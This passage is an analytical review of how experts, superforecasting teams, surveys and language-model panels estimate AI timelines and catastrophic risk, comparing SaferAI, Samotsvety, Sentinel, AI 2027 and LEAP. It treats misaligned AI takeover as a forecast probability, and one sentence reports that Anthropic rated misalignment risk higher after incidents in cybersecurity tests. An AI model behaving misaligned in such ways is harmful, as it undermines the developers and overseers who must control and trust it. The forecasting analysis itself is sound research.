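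Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after seeing the laboratory result, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. Their median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They gave a median of 0.7% for the case in which a repeat of the experiment found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. Such a result would be a more useful warning sign than one from a written test, because the experiment measures something closer to the danger.

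### Language models in every seat

SaferAI used simulated experts to save time. In *Scalable Delphi*, which first appeared in February 2026, Lorenz and Fritz went further by giving every role in a Delphi study to language models. Five simulated panellists with different professional backgrounds make the estimates, and another model mediates between rounds. The study can be repeated whenever the evidence changes, which would suit a field where tests go out of date quickly.

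No one can observe the true chance that a given kind of attack succeeds, so Lorenz and Fritz looked for failures that would rule the method out. They checked whether the panel was accurate on similar questions with known answers, and whether its estimates responded to evidence and agreed with those of human experts.

To test the panel's accuracy, the researchers used published scores on three cybersecurity tests, including Cybench. They hid one AI system's score and asked the panel to estimate it from the other systems' scores. The correlation between estimated and true scores was 0.87 to 0.95 in the first version of the paper and 0.91 to 0.98 in the revised version, which used newer models. A correlation of 1 would mean that estimates and true scores rise together in a straight line, and 0 would mean they have no linear relationship. The two leading models on the panel were off by about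 5 percentage points on average. Guessing the average of the other systems' scores would have been off by 12 to 20 points.

These are good results, but they concern AI test scores. The difficult part of SaferAI's method is judging what a test score means for crime, and a panel could predict every Cybench score correctly without knowing anything about how scores relate to crime. The panellists were also overconfident. Depending on the test, their ranges contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases.

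To test how the panel responded to evidence, Lorenz and Fritz removed the names of the AI systems and the descriptions of the tests. The correlation for Cybench fell from 0.97 to −0.22, so the panel could not make useful estimates without this information. Most of the recovery came from restoring the names, while restoring the test descriptions made little difference. The panel's skill therefore seems to come largely from knowing which AI systems are good.

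The comparison with humans used the two groups from SaferAI's pilot. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from Group A's by 5 percentage points on average, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6. Claude Opus 4.1's estimates differed from Group A's by 12.8 points and tended to be higher. Agreement with Group A doesn't establish that GPT-5.1's estimates were accurate, because if Group B was right about how little the puzzles reveal, both sets of estimates were wrong in much the same way.

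On SaferAI's ransomware scenario, the language models again came close to the humans on probabilities but differed on the numbers of attackers and attempts. They also underestimated ransom payments, which Lorenz and Fritz traced to a misunderstanding. The information sheet gave the share of victims who pay as 30% and their average payment as $550,000. The question was about the $550,000, but most of the simulated panellists multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000. With clearer wording, GPT-5.1 stayed within 6% of the human median. The $165,000 figure is 70% too low, and the largest gap SaferAI had found between its own panels was also 70%, so the same misunderstanding may explain some of the apparent caution in SaferAI's study.

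Being able to find and fix such an error is a real advantage of using models over a human panel that finished its work months ago. But researchers noticed the error because the models disagreed with human experts. They would probably have missed a misreading that brought the models closer to the humans.

The opinions of five simulated panellists are also not independent. In the ransomware study, after the mediator's feedback, estimates from different roles played by the same model differed by only 0.5 points on average, while estimates from the same role played by different models differed by 4.4 points. Replacing the security specialists with five identical superforecasters changed the pilot's estimates by 2 or 3 points. Using models from several companies would therefore add more variety than inventing more roles.

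Lorenz and Fritz accept that none of their tests can prove the estimates right. Language models learn from what experts have written, so they can pick up the experts' errors along with their knowledge. A simulated panel that perfectly reproduced the virologists' forecasts for the laboratory experiment would have predicted that 40% of novices would succeed with AI, and been wrong by 35 percentage points.

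### Company frameworks and the EU code

This work could have an official use under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which describes how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. The code calls for developers of the most advanced models to carry out risk modelling with "state of the art" methods but doesn't define the term, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* finds no consensus on what it should mean. SaferAI designed its method for the dangers that the code lists: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. So far it has applied the method in detail only to cyberattacks, and there is no sign that the EU or a leading AI company has adopted its estimates.

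Companies still mostly describe the remaining risk in words. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 2026, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as "low rather than very low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Readers can't tell whether "low" means one in a hundred or one in ten thousand, so a regulator couldn't compare it with a numerical limit. SaferAI's estimate of 40% to 65% isn't a firm basis for regulation either, since it came from five experts in a two-hour call. But SaferAI published the anonymous individual estimates and some of the reasons for them, so anyone who thinks the range is too high can check how the experts reached it.

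## Forecasts of AI catastrophe by small teams

Most of the specialists on those panels had never had their forecasts scored for accuracy. Some small teams instead recruit people who have forecast other events accurately, and these people discuss a question and publish a joint estimate. The best known team is Samotsvety, which in 2022 estimated a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI before 2100. Its 11 forecasters' individual estimates ranged from 3% to 91.5%.

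### Samotsvety's record

Misha Yagudin, Nuño Sempere and Eli Lifland started Samotsvety as a team in CSET-Foretell, a forecasting competition later renamed INFER. They then invited people who had forecast very accurately and commented sensibly on public forecasting sites. Some strong forecasters joined through social connections, which tilted the group towards effective altruism, a movement that funds much of the work on catastrophic AI risk.

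Samotsvety has an impressive forecasting record. It quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote that the team won CSET-Foretell with a score about twice as good as the runner-up's. Samotsvety's track-record page shows its members in the top four places on INFER's overall leaderboard in September 2022. On Good Judgment Open, Yagudin had a Brier score of 0.191, against a median of 0.283. A Brier score is the average squared difference between a person's forecast probabilities and what happened, so lower is better. The team's fourth place on a betting site is weaker evidence, because it came from one large bet that Russia would invade Ukraine.

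### A 25% chance of takeover

Most members had read or skimmed Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, and the group discussed it section by section over several weekly meetings. Almost everyone seemed to put the chance of such AI disempowering humanity by 2070 at 5% or more, and many at 10% or more, although Lifland had expected a lot of scepticism. His account doesn't include group estimates for Carlsmith's six steps. Lifland had made his own estimates as one of the report's reviewers, and his overall probability was among the three highest.

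He then sent the members a survey. Three of its five questions came from the FTX Foundation, the charity of a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed two months later. Samotsvety (2022) published these results:

| Question | All 11 | Five without close ties to effective altruism | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 | 25% | 14% | 3% to 91.5% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 38% | 23% | 4% to 98% |
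| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 26% | 10% to 70% |
| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 77% | 45% to 80% |

The first row assumes that no other catastrophe prevents advanced AI from being built. The third column covers people who were not highly engaged in effective altruism before they joined, though several became more involved afterwards.

Lifland combined the answers by dropping the highest and lowest and taking the geometric mean of the odds of the rest. Dropping them made little difference. Including the 3% and the 91.5% would raise the takeover estimate from 25% to about 27%, and the same change would raise the 38% to about 42%. The rule matters more for the smaller group, where the 14% is based on only three answers.

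The five outsiders thought AGI by 2100 slightly more likely than the whole group did, but a takeover much less likely, so the disagreement was mainly about whether advanced AI would turn out badly. Lifland published the outsiders' figures to reduce concern about in-group bias. The figures do help, but they also suggest that any such bias is large.

Readers can't check much of the reasoning. Lifland published ranges instead of individual answers, and gave no rationales because the forecasters had no time to write them. The order of steps also differs from the IDEA protocol, in which experts make a private estimate before they talk. Without published estimates from before the weekly meetings, readers can't tell whether the discussions moved members' estimates closer together, further apart or not at all.

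### Eight forecasts of AGI

In January 2023 the research group Epoch asked Samotsvety for new AGI dates, and eight members gave them. This time Samotsvety (2023) published each member's forecast under a code, from F1 to F9 with F2 missing. AGI would arrive when a machine could pass a Turing test against determined judges, competing with a well-informed human who could consult experts. Members were to follow the spirit of this definition rather than the letter.

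On average, the eight team members gave a 31% chance of AGI by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. The year by which they gave AGI a 50% chance ranged from 2034 to 2060, with a mean of 2041 and a median of 2038. The mean is later than the median because two members chose 2050 and 2060. For the probabilities, the choice of average hardly mattered, because the answers were much closer together than those on takeover. All eight answers for 2030 were between 20% and 40%.

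Samotsvety also published 95% intervals, which show how much the eight members' forecasts differ, not how uncertain the team is about AGI. The team used a crude method, adding and subtracting 1.96 standard deviations. As a result, the interval for the year by which AGI is 90% likely begins in 2008, 15 years before the meeting.

Four months earlier, the group had given a 32% chance of AGI by late 2042. It now gave almost the same chance for 2030 and described the old figures as "a bit lower" than the new ones, which understates a shift of about 12 years. Members attributed the change to more time to think, less reliance on sceptical base rates and their experience with the latest AI systems. ChatGPT had come out between the two forecasts. The definition of AGI had also changed. The FTX Foundation's version required an economic transformation as profound as the one cheap AI could cause by replacing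 all human labour, which could come years after a machine passes a Turing test.

### Sentinel's weekly estimates

Sempere later founded Sentinel with Rai Sur to watch for large catastrophes while they are still developing. Sentinel drew its forecasters from Samotsvety and has them work on short time-scales, which it considers best suited to forecasting by judgment. In an undated list, Sentinel names five forecasters, including Sempere, and calls its emergency response team "somewhat inactive".

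Each week, software collects millions of news items and language models pick out the most important. The forecasters then discuss these and assign probabilities, with one of them leading the work that week. Samotsvety (2024), a joint post by seven forecasters, covers catastrophes that could kill over a million people in a year. It gives the result of the best available model where there is one, and otherwise the geometric mean of the forecasters' odds.

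Sentinel's newsletter prints the range of individual answers beside the joint estimate. In April 2026, its forecasters gave a 14% chance (range 5% to 25%) that a cyberattack or campaign would cause more than $15 billion in damage within a year (Sempere 2026, *Sentinel Global Risks Watch*). Their comparison cases included three email worms from the early 2000s. They gave a 1.6% chance that an attack would make the American stock market fall by at least 27% within ten trading days.

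Both questions close on 20 April 2027. Share prices will settle the second, but people may disagree about the first because it depends on how much damage an attack did. Even a clear outcome would be little evidence of whether a single 14% forecast was accurate. Sentinel needs dozens of such questions before its record on AI is informative, and a weekly newsletter is a good way to collect them.

The range also shows when one person accounts for a result. In the same issue, the estimated chance of an American civil war rose from 1.6% to 2% if an electoral reform took effect, largely because one forecaster's estimate rose from 2.5% to 7%. Sentinel explained this in the text, and readers could not have learned it from the average alone.

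### Dates that keep moving

In November 2026, Sentinel moved its forecast date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028 (Croxton, 2026, *‘I was seriously wrong’*). Both dates are well beyond the short time-scales the team was meant to work on.

The AI Futures Project, a small research group that includes Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, revises its dates in public more often. It publishes its members' individual forecasts and the model behind them, though it did not choose those members purely for their accuracy in forecasting competitions. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described superintelligence arriving in 2027, the authors' most likely year rather than their median.

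| Forecaster | Milestone | Earlier forecast | Later forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety | AGI, under two definitions | 32% by late 2042 (September 2022) | 31% by 2030 (January 2023) |
| Sentinel | Superhuman AI | 2031 | About 2028 (November 2026) |
| Kokotajlo | AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers | Median of late 2029 (about the start of 2026) | Median of mid-2028 (April 2026) |
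| Kokotajlo | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | 50% before 2029 (August 2026) | Likely in 2027 (November 2026) |

Every row moves towards an earlier date, which could mean that the forecasters react too slowly. If they can predict that their next revision will make the date earlier, they should revise it now. But the table leaves out shifts towards later dates. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the scenario's progression from fully automated coding to superintelligence would begin in late 2027 and end in mid-2029. By July, new data had raised the estimated pace to about 75%.

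*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives several reasons for the April revision. The team mainly used the length of software tasks that AI can complete, as measured by the evaluation organisation METR, to make its forecasts. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time of this length from 5.5 months to four, based on data. He also cut the task length he thought an AI would need to replace programmers from three years to one, based on his impression of one model, Claude Opus 4.6. By August the team doubted that any finite task length would show that AI could replace programmers, and preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds programmers up (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*).

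The November revision came from METR's new estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. On those figures, AI alone multiplied the rate of progress by about 1.7 (2^0.8). METR would not have been surprised by any overall rate from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one, which would put AI's multiplier between about 1.2 and 2.4. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that the 1.7 figure is five months ahead of their original scenario. They published quickly because they considered the news urgent, and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

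When forecasters revise openly, critics can see which input changed and judge whether the change was reasonable. Open revision is less useful to readers who want a stable date for planning. In February the same forecasters described progress as slower than in their scenario, and in November they described a return to 2027.

### Whether a forecasting record carries over to AI

Samotsvety acknowledges that its track record comes mostly from questions about geopolitics and technology that resolve within 12 months. Its members may get no feedback for decades on a forecast of an AI takeover by 2100.

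The spread of answers within the team also weakens its claim to authority. A small team doesn't need to represent expert opinion if its members are chosen for their accuracy, but here people with excellent track records gave answers of 3% and 91.5%. The skill they were chosen for did not lead them to agree, and 11 people are too few to show whether opinion clusters around the average or splits into camps.

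Supporters can reply that a known record is better than none, and most AI researchers have no forecasting record at all. Superforecasters also predicted the results of the laboratory experiment with novices more accurately than virologists did. But they have done badly at predicting the pace of AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that over 18 months superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, while AI experts underestimated it less. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Superforecasters expected less from AI than the specialists did in both cases, which made their forecasts more accurate for the laboratory experiment and less accurate for AI progress.

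Samotsvety doesn't fit that pattern. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that in October 2022, superforecasters in a large tournament gave about a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Three months later, Samotsvety gave a 31% chance of AGI by 2030 under its own definition. The questions differ, but hardly enough to explain a gap of 30 points. Given the evidence as of late 2026, Samotsvety's forecast looks far more sensible. Both groups had strong forecasting records, so the more likely reason Samotsvety did better is that its members had studied AI.

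Lifland's own ranking supports the view that a competition record is not the main qualification. He trusted individuals with good judgment who had spent a lot of time on AI risk, such as Carlsmith, more than Samotsvety's joint forecasts. He ranked other superforecasters below Samotsvety, though he admitted he was biased. He gave little weight to large surveys of AI experts because he thought those experts rarely consider very powerful AI.

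Studying AI doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Benjamin Todd, who follows the field closely and was more optimistic about progress than most forecasters, had given a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by December 2027. Researchers using AI proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. But misses like this show that short-range AI questions can now be scored, so teams no longer have to rely on their records in forecasting elections and wars for credibility. Superforecasters seem to have learned from their own misses. By June 2026, their median year for AI that completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time was 2028, two years earlier than the experts' median, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

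Good scores on short-range questions would still leave the catastrophe estimates mostly untested. A team could predict every benchmark and revenue figure correctly and know nothing about whether a superhuman system would obey its developers, the question on which Samotsvety's members disagreed most.

### A shared milieu

Members of these teams have ties to people who work on AI risk. Tolga Bilge has forecast for both Samotsvety and Sentinel, and co-wrote *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026) for ControlAI, a campaign group. Lifland and Kokotajlo both reviewed Carlsmith's report before working together on *AI 2027*. Scott Alexander, whose praise Samotsvety quotes, also co-wrote the scenario.

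The estimates could still be right, since people may join such circles because the evidence worries them. But members who hear the same arguments may make the same mistakes, in which case averaging their answers cancels out fewer errors than it seems to. Samotsvety's reading list began with a long argument for taking AI risk seriously. In 2023 its members discussed how far to correct for the selection of arguments they had encountered, and warned that those most interested in AI might have been the most likely to take part. Recruiting strong forecasters with no connection to effective altruism, and publishing their figures before they join the discussion, would test how much these biases affect the estimates.

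### Who uses the figures

Most of the documented users belong to the same network. Epoch AI wanted the 2023 dates for a review of AI timelines, and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours includes them in its review of expert forecasts, *Shrinking AGI timelines*. The newsletter Future Matters reported the 2022 results but gave the 25% as the chance of an existential catastrophe through a takeover, although the survey question was only about the takeover itself.

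The record helps to raise money. *Sentinel Funding Memo* (Sempere and Sur, 2024) introduces Sempere to donors with Alexander's praise of Samotsvety. A year later Sentinel had secured $700,000 of a planned $1.6 million budget, according to *Sentinel* (Sur and Sempere, 2025). Donors may be right to fund an early-warning service based on a short-range record, because the service provides short-range warnings.

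Journalists prefer to report the forecasts' dates. When the AI Futures Project released a new model around the start of 2026, four newspapers, including *The Guardian* and *The Washington Post*, compared its new median with its old most likely year, according to the team. This made the forecast appear to have moved back further than it had. The team accepted part of the blame because it had not displayed its old medians prominently. Croxton's article on the November revisions ran in Defense One, a news site about the American military, so the revised dates probably reached some officials, but this doesn't show that any government used them to make a decision.

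## What rounds and discussion add to a one-shot survey

Samotsvety and similar teams consist of a few people who mostly know each other. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, by contrast, leads surveys of AI researchers that go to every author her team can reach from leading AI conferences. Each respondent answers once, alone. Adding discussion helps organisers catch misread questions. The evidence for the other supposed benefits of rounds, feedback and discussion is weaker, and a careful one-shot survey can provide some of them too.

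### The surveys of AI authors

Grace and her co-authors ran the first survey in 2016 and described it in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They repeated it in 2022 with almost the same questions. In 2023 they expanded from two conferences to five conferences and a journal, wrote to about 20,000 people and paid respondents $50 each, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Even odds that machines can do every task | Even odds that machines can do every occupation |
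|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | About 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

In these surveys, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is much stricter than Müller and Bostrom's "most human professions". "Full automation of labour" means that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions concern what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

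The 2023 results are still the latest in the series. AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024 but does not appear to have published the results. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. That finding is about policy preferences, so it can't be used to update the dates.

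### Dates that depend on the wording

The 2023 respondents expected machines to be able to do every occupation 69 years after they could do every task, even though occupations consist of tasks and machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Grace's team randomly assigned 1,714 people to the question about tasks and 774 to the one about occupations, so a difference of opinion between the groups is unlikely to explain the gap.

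Grace and colleagues don't know why respondents gave later dates for occupations than for tasks. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Those asked about occupations first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop staff and AI researchers, then named a job likely to be among the last that machines could take over. Thinking about a difficult example may have led them to give later dates. Some may also have imagined employers actually replacing staff, although the question told them not to.

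A second wording effect affects the 2047 figure. Half the respondents gave the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. The others gave the chance that it would arrive within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The first group put even odds at 17 years and the second at 34. Grace and colleagues weighted the two versions equally because nobody knows which is more accurate.

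Analysing the 2023 survey also required turning each person's three points into a full curve and averaging the curves. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) points out that both steps require judgment calls. A reader who wants one date from the survey could therefore defend 2040, 2047, 2057 or 2116.

The questions about catastrophe had a similar problem. Each respondent saw one of three versions of a question about AI causing human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5% for the general version, 5% for the version limited to the next 100 years, and 10% for the version in which the cause was humans' inability to control AI. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so a catastrophe with that cause can't be more likely than one with any AI cause. The data support AI Impacts' more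 modest conclusion that the median researcher gives at least a 5% chance whatever the wording.

### A panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) falls between a one-shot survey and a Delphi study. Since June 2025 the institute has sent the same people five or six new questions about once a month, and it plans to continue for at least three years. The first three waves included 339 experts: 119 in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. The institute also questions 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

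Experts on the panel can compare their answers with the group's when results come out, but they have no moderated discussion and no second round in which they must reconsider. The institute planned to start repeating old questions in the second year. Experts can earn $2,000 a year for taking part, plus prizes for accurate forecasts and well-argued reasons. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey.

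The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in spring 2026 the median expert on the LEAP panel expected AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives this century. That is close to the researcher survey's 2047, but the two define AGI differently. LEAP's definition leaves out physical work, which should make AGI easier to achieve, but it also requires that AGI be on sale at no more than five times the cost of human labour and that most of the panel agree it exists. The similar dates are therefore weak evidence that either group is right.

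### Misread questions

Organisers of a small discussion can notice when someone has answered the wrong question. In SaferAI's cyber pilot, the organisers found that two of the seven people who finished had misunderstood what they were estimating. In 2023, Grace's team asked survey respondents how much slower AI progress would have been over the past decade if an input such as funding had been half as large. Far more people than expected answered 0% or 100%, so the team suspected a misunderstanding, but it could not go back and ask them.

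Testing questions beforehand reduces this problem. Grace's team asked people to think aloud while taking draft versions, to learn how they interpreted each question. Saeri's team did the same before its Delphi, but after three rounds of written feedback it was still unclear whether the $100 billion threshold meant one disaster or a running total.

LEAP also shows that repeated surveys can leave a misreading in place. The organisers dropped a question about AI use in school lessons because so many people had misinterpreted it, but they kept another question with a subtler fault. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* originally said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but the question had asked what percentage of the panel would describe progress as rapid in 2030.

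Those two numbers can differ a lot. Suppose a panellist gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to call it rapid if it happens and 10% to do so if it doesn't. Their answer to the question should be 26% (0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10%). The institute worded the question that way so it could score the answers in 2030. It corrected its text after readers noticed the error, but at least one superforecaster had answered the simpler question by mistake. Nobody can tell how many others did, so the 23% is hard to interpret under either description. A ten-minute conversation with a few panellists would probably have exposed the confusion.

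### Reasons and uncertainty

Experts and superforecasters wrote over 600,000 words explaining their forecasts in LEAP's first three waves. These explanations can show what a disagreement is about. For example, when the panel estimated the chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity, some forecasters expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first. A researcher could study that expectation separately by looking at, say, how governments have responded to accidents in other industries.

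A one-shot survey can also collect reasons, as Grace's team did by putting open questions to a random subset of its respondents. Rounds let respondents answer each other's reasons, which is useful only if they read those reasons and respond.

Experts can also report their uncertainty in a single questionnaire. Grace's respondents gave three points on a curve, and LEAP's panellists usually give a central estimate and the limits of the range they consider 50% likely. A wide spread of forecasts can mean that each expert is unsure or that the experts disagree with one another, and LEAP's organisers have used the panellists' answers to separate the two.

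Suppose one expert forecasts that AI will assist with 10% of working hours and another forecasts 30%, each with a standard deviation of 5 points. The variance within each forecast is 25, and the variance between the two central estimates is 100, so disagreement accounts for 80% of the total. Across LEAP's questions, disagreement accounted for 51% and individual uncertainty for 49%. Even a discussion that brought every expert to the same central estimate would therefore remove only about half of the variation, and reducing the rest would require new evidence.

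### Changes of mind

Between the 2022 and 2023 researcher surveys, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years earlier, after moving only one year in the previous six. The respondents were mostly different people, and the second survey covered more conferences. Grace and colleagues found that including more conferences had no notable effect on opinion, so researchers' views probably changed. But the results can't show who changed their minds or by how much.

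In the first and eighth waves of LEAP, about nine months apart, panellists estimated how important a technology AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where electricity is level 8 and agriculture level 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Some individuals changed their answers by more. While 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% went up and 11% went down by more than one level.

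These revisions followed nine months of news, so they don't show that hearing other people's arguments changes minds. The best evidence on that comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants, a mix of superforecasters and specialists, had incentives both to forecast accurately and to argue persuasively. After months of argument, there was still a 35-fold gap between the two groups on the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030. Saeri and colleagues cite tournament estimates of 0.01% to 0.35%, with superforecasters at the low end and specialists at the high end.

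### Agreement and noise

Some of the movement in LEAP's answers may be noise. A panellist might answer differently the next day, with no new information, because they forgot their previous answer or read the scale a little differently. A one-shot survey can't measure this noise, but LEAP could by repeating a question after a week, when little would have happened to change anyone's view.

A large sample can make respondents seem to agree more than they do. The confidence band around the HLMI forecast was narrower in 2023 than in 2022, which Grace and colleagues attribute to having more respondents. The larger sample let them estimate the average opinion more precisely, but individual forecasts remained very far apart.

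Respondents may not have realised how far apart their answers were. When asked how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date of HLMI, 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot". Even one round of feedback would have shown them how their answers compared with the rest of the group's. It might also have led some of them to move their answers towards the middle without good reason, as RAND's early experiments suggest.

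### No direct comparison

No published study appears to have put the same question about AI to comparable experts both as a one-shot survey and as a Delphi. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a review that found 13 Delphi studies on the future of AI between 2014 and 2024. But these differ from the large surveys in their panels and questions as well as their method, so comparing the results can't isolate the effect of the rounds.

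A fairly simple experiment could test whether feedback between rounds improves forecasts. Organisers could adapt RAND's 1964 trial by randomly dividing one sample of AI researchers into two groups. Both groups would answer twice, but only one would see other people's answers and reasons in between. If the questions covered the next 12 months, the organisers could later check which group had forecast better.

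### What structure leaves unsolved

More rounds can't correct a poor choice of respondents. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how an audience at Harvard answered an adapted version of the researcher survey's general question about extinction. The audience's mean answer before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers. Self-selection probably explains much of the gap, though the wording and the date also differed.

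The one-shot surveys are arguably less prone than the structured studies to attracting people who are already worried about AI. The 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so it gave worried people little reason to reply more often than others. Respondents who had thought little about the social effects of very advanced AI gave the same 5% median as everyone else. By contrast, Saeri's panellists knew they were joining a study of AI risk, and many had nominated themselves.

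LEAP takes more of experts' time than a single survey and had a lower response rate. About 7% of the roughly 4,000 experts on its sampling lists took part, and the number completing a survey fell by 23% after the first wave. People with ties to effective altruism made up 28% of the first wave's respondents but 14% of the experts originally selected. Employees of leading AI companies made up 8% of respondents but 18% of those selected. The organisers adjusted the weights to correct for both differences and found that the main results hardly changed. Weighting can't correct for differences between people in the same group who answer and those who don't, for example if a company's more cautious staff are more likely to respond.

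Asking a question again in each round also repeats any flaw in its format. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) cites an earlier experiment by the institute. People asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage gave a median of 5%, while those asked for odds of "1 in X", with examples such as being struck by lightning, gave 1 in 15 million.

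AI Impacts replies that researchers have observed this effect only once, and that AI researchers who have thought hard about the subject don't give lower numbers than the rest. Both points are reasonable, but neither shows that percentages are the better format. A Delphi that used percentages in every round would never reveal the effect. Testing several formats requires many respondents, so it is easier in a large one-shot survey than in a panel of 20.

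The hardest problem is the lack of outcomes to score. Even on nearer questions, forecasters can underestimate AI progress. In 2023 researchers gave AI even odds of solving long-standing mathematical problems, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years, and the AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis came after three. LEAP's experts did little better on a test of difficult programming tasks, with a median forecast that the top score would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that an OpenAI model scored 33% on one set of the questions soon after the survey closed.

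Scores on near-term forecasts also have not favored either camp. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares forecasts on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall, so their records give no reason to prefer either group's estimate of catastrophic risk. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* finds that people who expect AGI soon forecast that year about as accurately as people who expect it late.

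### Four percentages that cannot be ranked

The best-known estimates of AI catastrophe differ in almost every part of the question:

| Exercise | Who answered | What counts | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford poll, 2008 | People at a conference on global catastrophic risk | Superintelligent AI kills everyone | 2100 | Median 5% |
| Researcher survey, 2023 | 1,321 published AI authors | Extinction, or permanent and severe disempowerment | None | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
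| Persuasion tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters and specialists | AI kills over a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people | 2030 | 0.01% to 0.35% |
| Three-round Delphi, 2025 | 120 experts who rated dangerous capabilities | Over a million deaths, a loss above $100 billion, or comparable harm | 2030 | Mean 21.5% |

The groups answered different questions, so their estimates don't show that the Delphi panel was the most worried and the superforecasters the least. One person could consistently give a 20% chance of a $100 billion loss by 2030, a 0.1% chance of 800 million deaths by then, and a 5% chance that humanity someday loses control of its future. The first two rows also don't show that opinion stayed the same for 15 years, because the 2023 question had no deadline and included outcomes in which everyone survives. The same level of worry should therefore have produced a higher number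 in 2023.

LEAP's estimates vary widely with the threshold for harm, even when the respondents stay the same. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert in LEAP's ninth wave gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median estimate that AI would cause the death of over a tenth of humanity by the same year was 1% if progress is slow until 2030 and 5% if it is rapid.

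Adjusting for the deadline doesn't work well either. If the yearly risk were constant, the experts' estimate of 1% by 2030 under rapid progress would imply about 15% by 2100, but they gave 10%. On the same assumption, their estimate of 0.08% by 2030 under slow progress would imply about 0.4% by 2050, but they gave 1%.

The choice of average also affects the comparison. The researcher survey's mean (16.2%) is fairly close to the Delphi's (21.5%), but the survey's median was only 5%, and the Delphi has no published median. Comparing how worried the groups are would require asking them all the same question and reporting the answers in the same way.

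### Cost and delay

The 2023 survey paid respondents roughly $100,000 in total for about 15 minutes each. LEAP would pay its 339 experts $678,000 a year if all of them completed every survey. In return, it gets forecasts on dozens of questions, the reasons for them and a record of who changed their mind. Questioning the panel for Saeri's Delphi took three months and publishing the results took another seven, while the first results of the 2023 survey came out within about three months. But a single-round survey isn't always fast, as the missing 2024 results show.

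Delays of this length matter when forecasts can shift by 13 years between one survey and the next. In LEAP's eighth wave, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete software tasks lasting 3.4 hours with 80% success. Three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for an Anthropic model, so a three-round study of the same question would have been out of date before its second round.

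Old figures also stay in use because nothing has replaced them. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), a November study of 241 language models, still uses the 2023 survey for its human comparison.

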